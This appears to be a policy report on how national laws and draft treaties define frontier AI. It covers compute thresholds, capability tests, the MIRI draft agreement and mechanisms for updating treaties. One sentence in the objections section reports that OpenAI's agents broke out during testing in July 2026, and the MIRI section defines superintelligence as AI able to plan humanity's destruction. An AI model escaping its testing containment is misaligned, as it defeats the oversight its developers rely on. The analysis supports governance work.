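The federal government chose a capability test. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of June 2026, contains no compute threshold. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building would qualify. If it does, they can voluntarily give the government access for 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing.

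The threshold is secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". They finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had still not released it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question could determine whether joint testing with allies continues.

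Press reports suggest that the order has limits not evident from its text. Hess (2026) writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that models are reportedly exempt if American companies publish their weights. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review covers only American developers' top products and excludes lower-cost software. If both reports are right, a model could score above the secret threshold and still not be reviewed.

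This kind of secrecy is avoidable. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that American export rules have long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She proposes the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests. Semafor's columnist is less troubled by the secrecy and argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives the government early notice of what is coming. That may justify hiding the test questions, but it is a weaker reason for hiding which models the government wants to see.

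"Voluntary" may also overstate the developers' freedom. De Mooy reports that in the eight weeks after the order, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week restricted rollout. She thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

Congress may replace some of these rules. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by two House members, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft released that June, evidently the same one, would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

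### Defining the developer instead of the model

The $500 million condition is a small step towards a definition based on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues for this approach. The rules would cover a developer because of, for example, how much it spends on AI research each year, and would apply to its conduct as a whole.

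One reason to base the test on the company is that the result depends less on how developers train their models. A threshold set between the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would probably have covered only GPT-4.5, the older and generally weaker model, whereas a rule for companies of OpenAI's size would have covered both. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks don't come from a single model. A company can fail to protect its research secrets, use unreleased models carelessly internally, or ignore warnings from its staff. A company-based rule would already apply during internal testing, when the incidents of 2026 happened. Small companies would also not have to wonder whether their next model will cross a threshold.

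California already has one rule of this type. Its whistleblower protections cover employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger from any of their company's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. The compute threshold determines only which companies must comply.

A developer test can miss a dangerous model built by a small company, and more small companies will be able to build one if capability keeps getting cheaper. Like a compute threshold, the test can give early warning about models from the biggest spenders, but it doesn't help once small companies catch up.

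Revenue is an especially poor measure of size. A start-up can raise a billion dollars from investors and train a leading model before it has many customers. Spending would be a better measure, but companies seldom report their AI spending separately. Either test could also cover a carmaker that spends heavily on self-driving software, unless it applied only to developers of general-purpose models. A company could also avoid a revenue test by splitting into several smaller ones, unless the law added up the revenue of affiliates, as the three states' laws do.

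Government laboratories would pose a further problem for a treaty because they may have no revenue. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another non-governmental body. That definition is reasonable in a law about business, but a treaty that copied it would exclude the military laboratories that rival states worry about most.

A test based on the developer doesn't identify which models to examine before release, and a large company may make hundreds. It seems best suited to ongoing duties such as security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, with a separate test to choose the models that need closer study.

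### Three invented models

Three hypothetical general-purpose models show how the definitions apply. All are on sale in every jurisdiction in the table above, and none of their developers has trained a larger model.

- **Alder** took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer has annual revenue of $20 billion.
- **Birch** took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer is a start-up with $80 million in revenue and a great deal of investors' money.
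- **Cedar** took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, including the synthetic text it learned from. Another start-up distilled it from Birch, and it is just as capable.

| Instrument | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Basic duties only, unless the Commission designates it |
| California, New York, Illinois | Not covered | Covered, with the lighter duties | Not covered |
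| South Korea | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| US executive order | Depends on a secret test | Depends on a secret test | Same score as Birch, but perhaps exempt |
| China, TC260 framework | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Great American AI Act, if passed | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |

Alder's developer is by far the richest of the three, but it has almost no duties outside Europe. The state laws' $500 million revenue condition doesn't affect it, because that condition applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. In Europe, the developer could argue that Alder no longer matches the best models. If it also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, American duties would apply to that model, but almost none would apply to Alder.

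Birch is the only model that every compute threshold covers, but its developer is exempt from the heavier duties in the three American states. The developer must still report incidents and publish basic facts about Birch, but the civil penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what consequences it would face for failing to do so. The original RAISE Act would have treated it as a large developer, because Birch's training would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The European rules on systemic risk have no revenue condition, so the start-up has the same main duties there as a large company.

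Cedar can do everything Birch can, but no compute threshold covers it. The European Commission could designate it if it had evidence of Cedar's abilities. The American cyber test should give Cedar the same result as Birch, unless the reported exemption for lower-cost software applies. Cedar is probably outside the rules in every other row of the table.

Cedar would have been a frontier model under New York's original wording, because its training would have cost about $5.6 million and the threshold for distilled models was $5 million. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute, and Cedar's developer had not. If Birch's developer had made Cedar as a cheaper version of its own product, the original law would have covered it, but the amended law would not. New York removed the provision that dealt most directly with small, capable models in order to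 make the two states' laws match.

### Whether the differences block a treaty

National laws can make a treaty harder to agree on because governments, companies and regulators get used to their own thresholds. European officials have written guidelines around the 10²⁵ threshold, and companies have prepared their paperwork to match. A legislature that has fought over a definition may not want to reopen the debate just because foreign negotiators prefer a different definition.

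New York's experience suggests this attachment is weaker than it looks. The state rewrote its definition 14 weeks after the governor signed the law, though the law wasn't in force yet and developers wanted the change because complying with two definitions would have cost them more than complying with one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common state approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". California has also told its officials to consider international standards and to follow a federal definition where it fits the purposes of the state law.

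Governments may still bargain over the threshold, because it determines whose companies are regulated. A threshold of 10²⁶ or higher would mainly affect developers with the most chips, and most of those are American. Washington might therefore want a lower threshold that covered more Chinese models, even though it would also cover smaller American companies. Beijing might prefer a high one that left those Chinese models out. These motives are guesses, but the same threshold would still affect the two countries differently.

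There are signs of agreement near 10²⁶. Belfield already called it a standard in 2024, though the EU had just chosen a threshold ten times lower. GCSP sees a "workable reference band" between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ for models that also go well beyond the earlier state of the art. But the three American states copied one definition, the federal bill is only a draft, and the Korean and Chinese entries rely on GCSP itself. Reusing the threshold from Biden's order also adds no new evidence that danger begins there.

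Even so, negotiators who can't prove which number is right may settle on one that several of their governments already use, since any other choice would need a new argument. The band is less useful than a single threshold, because whether a treaty covered a model inside it, such as one at 3 × 10²⁶, would depend on what "well beyond the earlier state of the art" means.

### Recognising each other's laws or agreeing a minimum

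Mutual recognition would let each government keep its own definition while accepting compliance with another's law. California, New York and Illinois have a small version of this in their incident-reporting rules. California may approve a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer then satisfies the state rule by following the federal one, and any breach of the federal rule also violates state law. New York also asks for copies of the reports. Illinois approves a federal rule only if the rule requires independent audits of similar strictness.

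Two allied governments could do something similar for reports on frontier models, so that companies would not have to file everything twice. This would not help with Alder, because no American state has a report on Alder for Europe to recognise. It would also require each government to trust the other's enforcement, which the United States and China do not.

A shared minimum would be less demanding. The treaty would require every party to apply certain duties to at least the models above a stated threshold, and parties could go further in their own laws. If one party's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and another's is 10²⁶, both already cover everything above 10²⁶, so neither has to change its threshold, though they would still have to count the same operations. Birch would be covered everywhere, Alder wherever a government chose to include it, and Cedar probably almost nowhere.

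The duties would need the same treatment. In Europe, Birch's developer has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. In California, it has to do little more than produce a basic report and disclose serious incidents. A minimum based on what both laws now require of it would therefore require little. Requiring more would mean changing American state law or persuading Congress to act.

Belfield proposed a stronger way to align national rules. An international agency would certify each country's system for regulating frontier AI, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the most advanced chips. The agency could accept small differences in wording between national laws, and access to chips would give governments a reason to join. But the proposal depends on a few countries controlling the supply of those chips, and China might see it as an export ban combined with inspections.

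The gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ therefore doesn't look like a serious obstacle, because a shared minimum can accommodate both. The lack of a public US federal definition is harder to work around. The federal government negotiates treaties, and its only definition in use depends on a secret score that covers cyber ability alone. No other country could agree to a threshold it isn't allowed to see. American negotiators could instead offer the 10²⁶ threshold from state laws, but those laws give them only limited support. California's act doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and Congress is considering a draft that would temporarily override some of these laws.

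## Definitions in draft AI treaties

Negotiators could work from draft treaties as well as national laws. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several drafts, most of which would restrict or ban training above a stated amount of compute. The thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand.

### The numbers in eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026. Four deal mainly with verification and leave the threshold open. The other four set numerical thresholds: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's list.

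| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Limit on a cluster's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given |
| A Narrow Path | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

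Two entries differ from the original papers. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to halt training above some threshold, but they mention 10²⁵ only as an example from other proposals, where crossing it brings "higher scrutiny" rather than a ban. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so he may know that they intended more than they wrote. Aguirre asks for reporting above 10²⁵, which is less strict than requiring a licence.

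Aguirre's proposal and A Narrow Path both set a ban at 10²⁷ operations, but A Narrow Path is much stricter in practice than that number suggests, because its speed limit is lower. A cluster running constantly at Aguirre's limit would reach 10²⁷ operations in 116 days, while one running at the limit in A Narrow Path would need more than three years. The limit in A Narrow Path is roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, so it would rule out a cluster of 16,000, which could train a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 66 days.

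Older proposals mostly set lower thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) recommended a ban above 10²⁴ operations, "around the size of ChatGPT", with an exception for an international consortium. Scholefield and colleagues report that a companion text, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set a threshold of 10²¹. They also describe a draft by Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. The campaign group PauseAI combined a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a limit on parameters and a clause on models expected to be more capable than GPT-4.

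The compute threshold in Miotti's ban therefore rose a thousandfold in about two years. Growth in the largest training runs, perhaps 25-fold in that time, explains only part of the increase.

### Below today's models or above them

A drafter has to decide whether a treaty should prevent a particular danger or stop AI progress altogether. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes both aims. Someone worried about unemployment might want no model to surpass existing ones, since even a small improvement could put people out of work. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and it would accept somewhat better models if it knew they were safe.

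MIRI nevertheless put its ban below the frontier, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Scaling laws can't be used to work this out, because their predictions hold only if methods and data stay the same and are hard to translate into real abilities. MIRI also wanted a margin for improvements in methods during the one or two years it expected to pass before any agreement took effect. Its ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars.

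A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP left room for growth in early 2025, when the largest runs had recently passed 10²⁶. But at recent growth rates, training compute increases tenfold in 17 months, so the newest models of late 2026 may already be close to that limit or over it. A threshold meant to allow some further progress can therefore amount to a freeze by the time governments agree on it.

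Low thresholds would ban more training, but they are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary cooling units, so the container looks ordinary from outside. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in under ten months. Reaching 10²⁷ in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which are difficult to hide. MIRI recognised that higher thresholds are easier to monitor but gave this little weight.

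### The MIRI draft, article by article

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, with commentary on each article. Article I prohibits developing artificial superintelligence, as well as activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

No inspector could safely test for that, so Article II adds a presumption. If a developer trains a model above the agreement's limits without permission, the parties assume it is trying to build superintelligence. The verbal definition states the agreement's purpose, but the parties use the numerical limits to identify violations, so a developer charged with one couldn't defend itself by showing that its model was harmless.

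The draft sets three thresholds for training compute:

- Above 10²² operations, a party must report the training run before it starts and hand over the code, the data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²³ operations, further training of an existing model is prohibited.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, all training is prohibited.

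Runs below 10²² operations need no approval. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform that many, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

The separate limit on post-training exists because people could keep using models made before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many had published weights that no government could recall. If the only limit were 10²⁴, anyone could improve one of these models using another 9 × 10²³ operations.

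Articles II and IV apply the limit to each run and don't specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together. Twenty runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations on one model would total 1.8 × 10²³, above the post-training limit, yet none would need approval. A final text should count all the training a model has received since the agreement began.

The counting rules are otherwise strict. Developers must count the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit arithmetic counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and is prohibited.

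The draft also has to define "cluster", because any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Link speed is the easiest of these to measure at a distance, but it may not remain a reliable sign of a cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which chips trained a model together using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Inspectors might then have to show that distant machines were sharing a task.

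Article IV allows exemptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ operations. Capability also matters under the draft, because inspectors can pause an approved training run if the model shows worrying capabilities.

Scher and colleagues write that they would have preferred to base every limit on capability. They settled for compute because a test can detect a catastrophic ability only once a model has it, and governments must then control the model's use as well as its training.

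The MIRI draft cites earlier treaties with numerical limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set warship limits that existing fleets already exceeded. The naval powers had to scrap dozens of ships, whereas the MIRI draft would leave the strongest existing models in use. Allowing those models makes the draft easier to accept, but it also gives an advantage to whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

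### Proposals in which capability decides

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, uses compute only to select models for examination. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and decide how to count compute, and they could add other measures. They would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause development. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

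This avoids banning a harmless model just because it is large. But the treaty does not define "unacceptable", which leaves the institutes to dispute what it means. An American institute would have to pause an American model under this undefined standard while trusting a Chinese institute to do the same.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, supports defining frontier AI by the band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. It presented this proposal in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at an event described in GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026). According to GCSP, the group would limit international rules to four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control.

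The requirement to exceed the previous state of the art suits this purpose badly. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models a month apart. The first model goes well beyond what existed before, but the second only matches the first and so falls outside the rules. A fixed test for each of the four risks would cover both models.

Other drafters avoid numbers. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* classifies AI by risk and bars systems of extreme risk until adequate safety measures exist. Aguirre attributes the danger of artificial general intelligence to its combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His approach suggests exempting narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays, because they lack generality. But a program that designs toxic molecules is also narrow, so this exemption would need exceptions.

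### One model through a layered definition

Drafters can combine these proposals into a definition with three layers. A compute threshold selects the models that need a closer look, an exemption excludes harmless kinds of system, and a capability test determines which of the rest face serious restrictions.

A hypothetical treaty sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, counted by the EU's method. Developers can apply for an exemption for specialised systems. All other models above the threshold must try to attack a simulated company network 50 times, and if a model succeeds at least 15 times, its developer must stop until it has adequate safeguards. An invented model called Hazel would go through the following steps.

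1. **Declaration.** Hazel will have 200 billion parameters and train on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. Post-training will add 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.64 × 10²⁵, so the developer declares the run before it starts and secures the weights.
2. **Exemption.** The developer plans to sell Hazel to banks as a programming assistant and asks for an exemption. The treaty body refuses, because Hazel can do much else.
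3. **Test during training.** Halfway through, Hazel succeeds in two of 50 attempts, and training continues.
4. **Final test.** After post-training, laboratories repeat the test and decide whether the developer may release the model.

The final test can produce a false alarm or a miss by chance. If Hazel had a long-run success rate of 20 per cent, below the 30 per cent pass mark, it could still reach the mark in a series of 50 attempts. If its true rate were 40 per cent, it could still fall short. If the attempts are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

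| Error | One laboratory decides | Two laboratories must both find a pass |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm (true rate 20%, treaty stops Hazel) | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| Miss (true rate 40%, treaty clears Hazel) | 5.4% | 10.5% |

Requiring a second laboratory to confirm the result nearly eliminates false alarms but doubles the chance of a miss. A government that expects its own models to be tested will want the confirmation, but one that fears its rival's models may not.

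Testing software that understates what a model can do is probably a bigger problem than bad luck. If the laboratories' software gets a 20 per cent success rate from Hazel but a skilled attacker could get 40 per cent, a single laboratory will clear this dangerous model 94 per cent of the time. More attempts with the same software wouldn't help.

Hazel might also be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore reject capability tests as the main trigger. They would use broad tests of ability only to decide when the compute threshold needs to change.

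After Hazel's release, the threshold can also miss a model distilled from it. If the developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion unpublished tokens that Hazel generated, the total is 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, including those used to generate the text. That is below the threshold, so nobody tests the smaller model.

Aguirre's method of counting would close this gap. *Keep the Future Human* counts the computation used to produce a model's training data, including the training of any model that generated it. Adding Hazel's 1.64 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. But public web pages now contain a lot of chatbot output, so a strict reading could add a large model's compute to a student's small project. The treaty could limit the rule to data that a developer deliberately generated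 or bought.

Drafters must also decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that passing today's tests doesn't prove a model is dangerous, since answering biology questions is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. He wants tests that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to provide evidence of safety. Righetti's standard would produce fewer false alarms than theirs but would probably miss more dangerous models. Miotti and Wasil's standard seems better suited to the most catastrophic risks, but they accept that developers can't yet fully explain how their models reach conclusions.

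### Objections to caps and to any treaty

One objection to a cap is that it gives up fairly certain benefits to avoid a danger that may never come. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would forgo useful abilities, impose costs on industry and end the American lead. They reply that existing models would remain available and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. But a government that put the chance at one in 100,000 could reasonably reject a cap at 10²⁴ operations and still agree to report large training runs.

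Others would pause only once the danger is visible. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that chips will have spread further by then. The incidents of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, lend this argument some support because they show that harm can begin before an evaluation is complete. But they don't show that a hundredth of the compute of the largest models was the right place to stop.

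Another approach is to let AI advance while building defences, such as more secure software and better protection against disease. Scher and colleagues consider this worthwhile but insufficient, because some attacks may remain cheaper than defending against them and because repairs take time. Their argument is more persuasive for biology than for software, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

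Enforcement may also threaten freedom. The MIRI draft would have governments track chips, inspect training data and monitor researchers, and an authoritarian state could misuse all of these powers. Scher and colleagues respond that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. This is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that superintelligence is near and sees the surveillance as the more immediate danger. The layered treaty would need less surveillance because it doesn't restrict research.

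Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think no treaty is achievable soon, however it defines frontier AI, because the major powers are rivals and ratification is slow. They would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. The US rejection of mandatory licensing, which the stricter drafts require, supports their doubts.

Scholefield and colleagues reply that governments can begin with incident reporting, security audits and checks on cloud customers, and that a serious accident might then create the political support for a treaty. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and adding restrictions in stages. Both plans rely on governments becoming more worried over time, but the main opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons did not become more worried.

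## Mechanisms for updating a definition after signature

Any threshold or test that negotiators choose for frontier AI will probably need to change within a few years. A treaty clause that only requires the parties to review the threshold every three years does not guarantee an update, because the parties could meet on schedule, disagree and leave the old threshold in force.

A working mechanism has to specify who may propose a change, what evidence the proposal needs, who decides, and by what majority. It also has to specify how soon the change becomes binding, whether a state may opt out, and what applies if nobody acts.

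### Four ways to change a treaty

Existing treaties differ on these questions. The table compares changes under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging substances, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1974 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS).

| | Montreal Protocol: adjustment | Chemical Weapons Convention: change to the schedules | SOLAS: tacit acceptance | Montreal Protocol: formal amendment |
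|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Any party | Any party | Any party | Any party |
| Evidence | Expert assessments at least every four years | Evaluation by the Director-General | None prescribed | Scientific and technical considerations |
| Who decides | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote | The change passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no party objects; otherwise all parties decide | Two-thirds vote in a committee | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote |
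| When it binds | 6 months after notification | 180 days after notification | Usually 18 to 30 months after notification | Once enough states ratify |
| Opt-out | No | No | Yes, by objecting | Yes, by not ratifying |
| If states stay silent | It binds them | It binds them | It binds them | It does not bind them |

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure places the greatest demands on its parties. The text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry, requires six months' notice of a proposal and allows a vote only after all efforts at consensus have failed. Another clause, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes the result binding on all parties, including those that voted against it.

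In December 1995, for example, the parties tightened the limit on HCFCs, a group of substitutes for older refrigerants. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that they replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight" in a formula for each country's limit. No parliament had to ratify the change, which took effect for every party on 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

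States accepted this partly because an adjustment can only change the limits on substances the protocol already covers. Adding a new substance takes a formal amendment. In September 1997 the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at one meeting. The adjustments bound all parties by the following June, but the amendment took effect in November 1999 and only for the states that had ratified it.

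The voting rule also protects the main groups of countries. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. If an AI treaty copied the first rule but counted AI chips instead of consumption, the United States could probably block any change alone. If it copied the second and required a separate majority among states with frontier developers, that group might consist of only the United States and China, and each would then have a veto.

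Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection to a proposed change to the schedules, the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, sends the decision to a meeting of all parties. After Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to the schedules, and Russia made its own proposal. After objections, the matter went to the full conference, which approved both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The additions took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal, and were the first changes to the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997.

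The delay did little harm because the convention's verbal definition covered Novichok even before the schedules listed it. An AI treaty that relied on a compute threshold alone would have no such definition to fall back on during a 20-month delay.

Maritime states adopted tacit acceptance because the earlier amendment procedure had failed. Amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 got it. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects is not bound, even if the amendment takes effect for others. This works for ships because the rules still apply to other countries' vessels when one country refuses. If the United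 States or China opted out of a new AI threshold, the change would not apply to many of the models it was meant to cover.

### Export controls on fast computers

For more than a decade the United States decided which computers needed an export licence based on their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials wanted to keep machines that could help design nuclear weapons away from rivals without costing American companies their ordinary sales.

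*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992. From 1996 the limit varied by country, and the later rows below apply to a group that included China, Russia and India.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
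| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about ten years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

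Buyers could also get around the limit by linking cheap computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One of its photographs shows a cluster at a research centre in India. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. (Clusters were harder to run than to build, as officials at an American weapons laboratory told the auditors.)

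Presidents had to justify each increase to Congress and then wait, at first for six months and later for 60 days. The law required them to report on whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) judged the increase of January 2001 inadequately justified, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reached the same conclusion about the next one. The government had predicted that ten named companies would be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002, but GAO contacted all ten and found only one that made them. The prediction had come from industry representatives, and a letter from a computer industry coalition had started the review. The increase still went ahead, because the law required a report but didn't make the increase conditional on the report's quality.

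The United States also had trouble coordinating changes with its allies. When it raised the limit in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States raised its export limit without the consensus of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting states that keeps common control lists. State Department officials told GAO that this might make later agreements harder to reach.

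Replacing the measure took much longer than raising the threshold. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments had called MTOPS a poor basis for controls. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a Washington think tank called for dropping it. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the controls altogether, but the law required him to keep them. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none, and there was no agreed alternative.

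The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS in April 2006. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS included simple calculations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become very good at, so it could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which the government considered more important for weapons work.

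The new measure counts only 64-bit calculations, in trillions per second (teraflops), and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a machine without vector processors reached at a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops (0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75) and a vector machine reached at 0.83 teraflops.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials could not document how they had arrived at the threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops. It adds that all but one of the 29 computers licensed under strict conditions since 2002 could now be exported to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department answered that computing changed too fast for the department to assess every possible military use.

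The better measure also went out of date. Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) implemented an increase that the Wassenaar states had agreed 18 months earlier, and further increases followed. By 2023 the limit stood at 29, and some business servers were approaching it. *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) raised it to 70, which was 93 times the limit 17 years earlier. The Wassenaar states expected the new limit to leave room for "a few years' growth".

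An AI treaty should state its threshold once and refer to it everywhere else. American regulations had a separate limit of 500 MTOPS in a rule on processing licence applications, and officials repeatedly forgot to change it when they raised the main limit.

A treaty needs a procedure for replacing the metric it uses to define frontier AI, as well as for changing the threshold. If training compute stops being a useful guide to capability, being able to raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP won't help much.

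Export controls, however, are meant to keep a technology from a rival, so they serve no purpose once the rival can buy it elsewhere. A safety rule, such as a duty to test a dangerous model, can still prevent harm when other companies have similar models.

### Update powers in AI rules

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to change the 10²⁵ compute threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators to supplement the threshold in the same way. It must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. An objection from either one blocks the change.

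The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise the threshold, but Ansari notes that it contains no formula for doing so automatically. The threshold therefore stays the same unless the Commission changes it. It was still 10²⁵ in April 2026, and no reports of a later change had appeared by the end of the year.

California gives its officials less power. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature, but only a new law can amend the definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them.

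The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the fastest procedure. The Director-General, who heads its technical body, may change the compute thresholds at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each member would have a veto.

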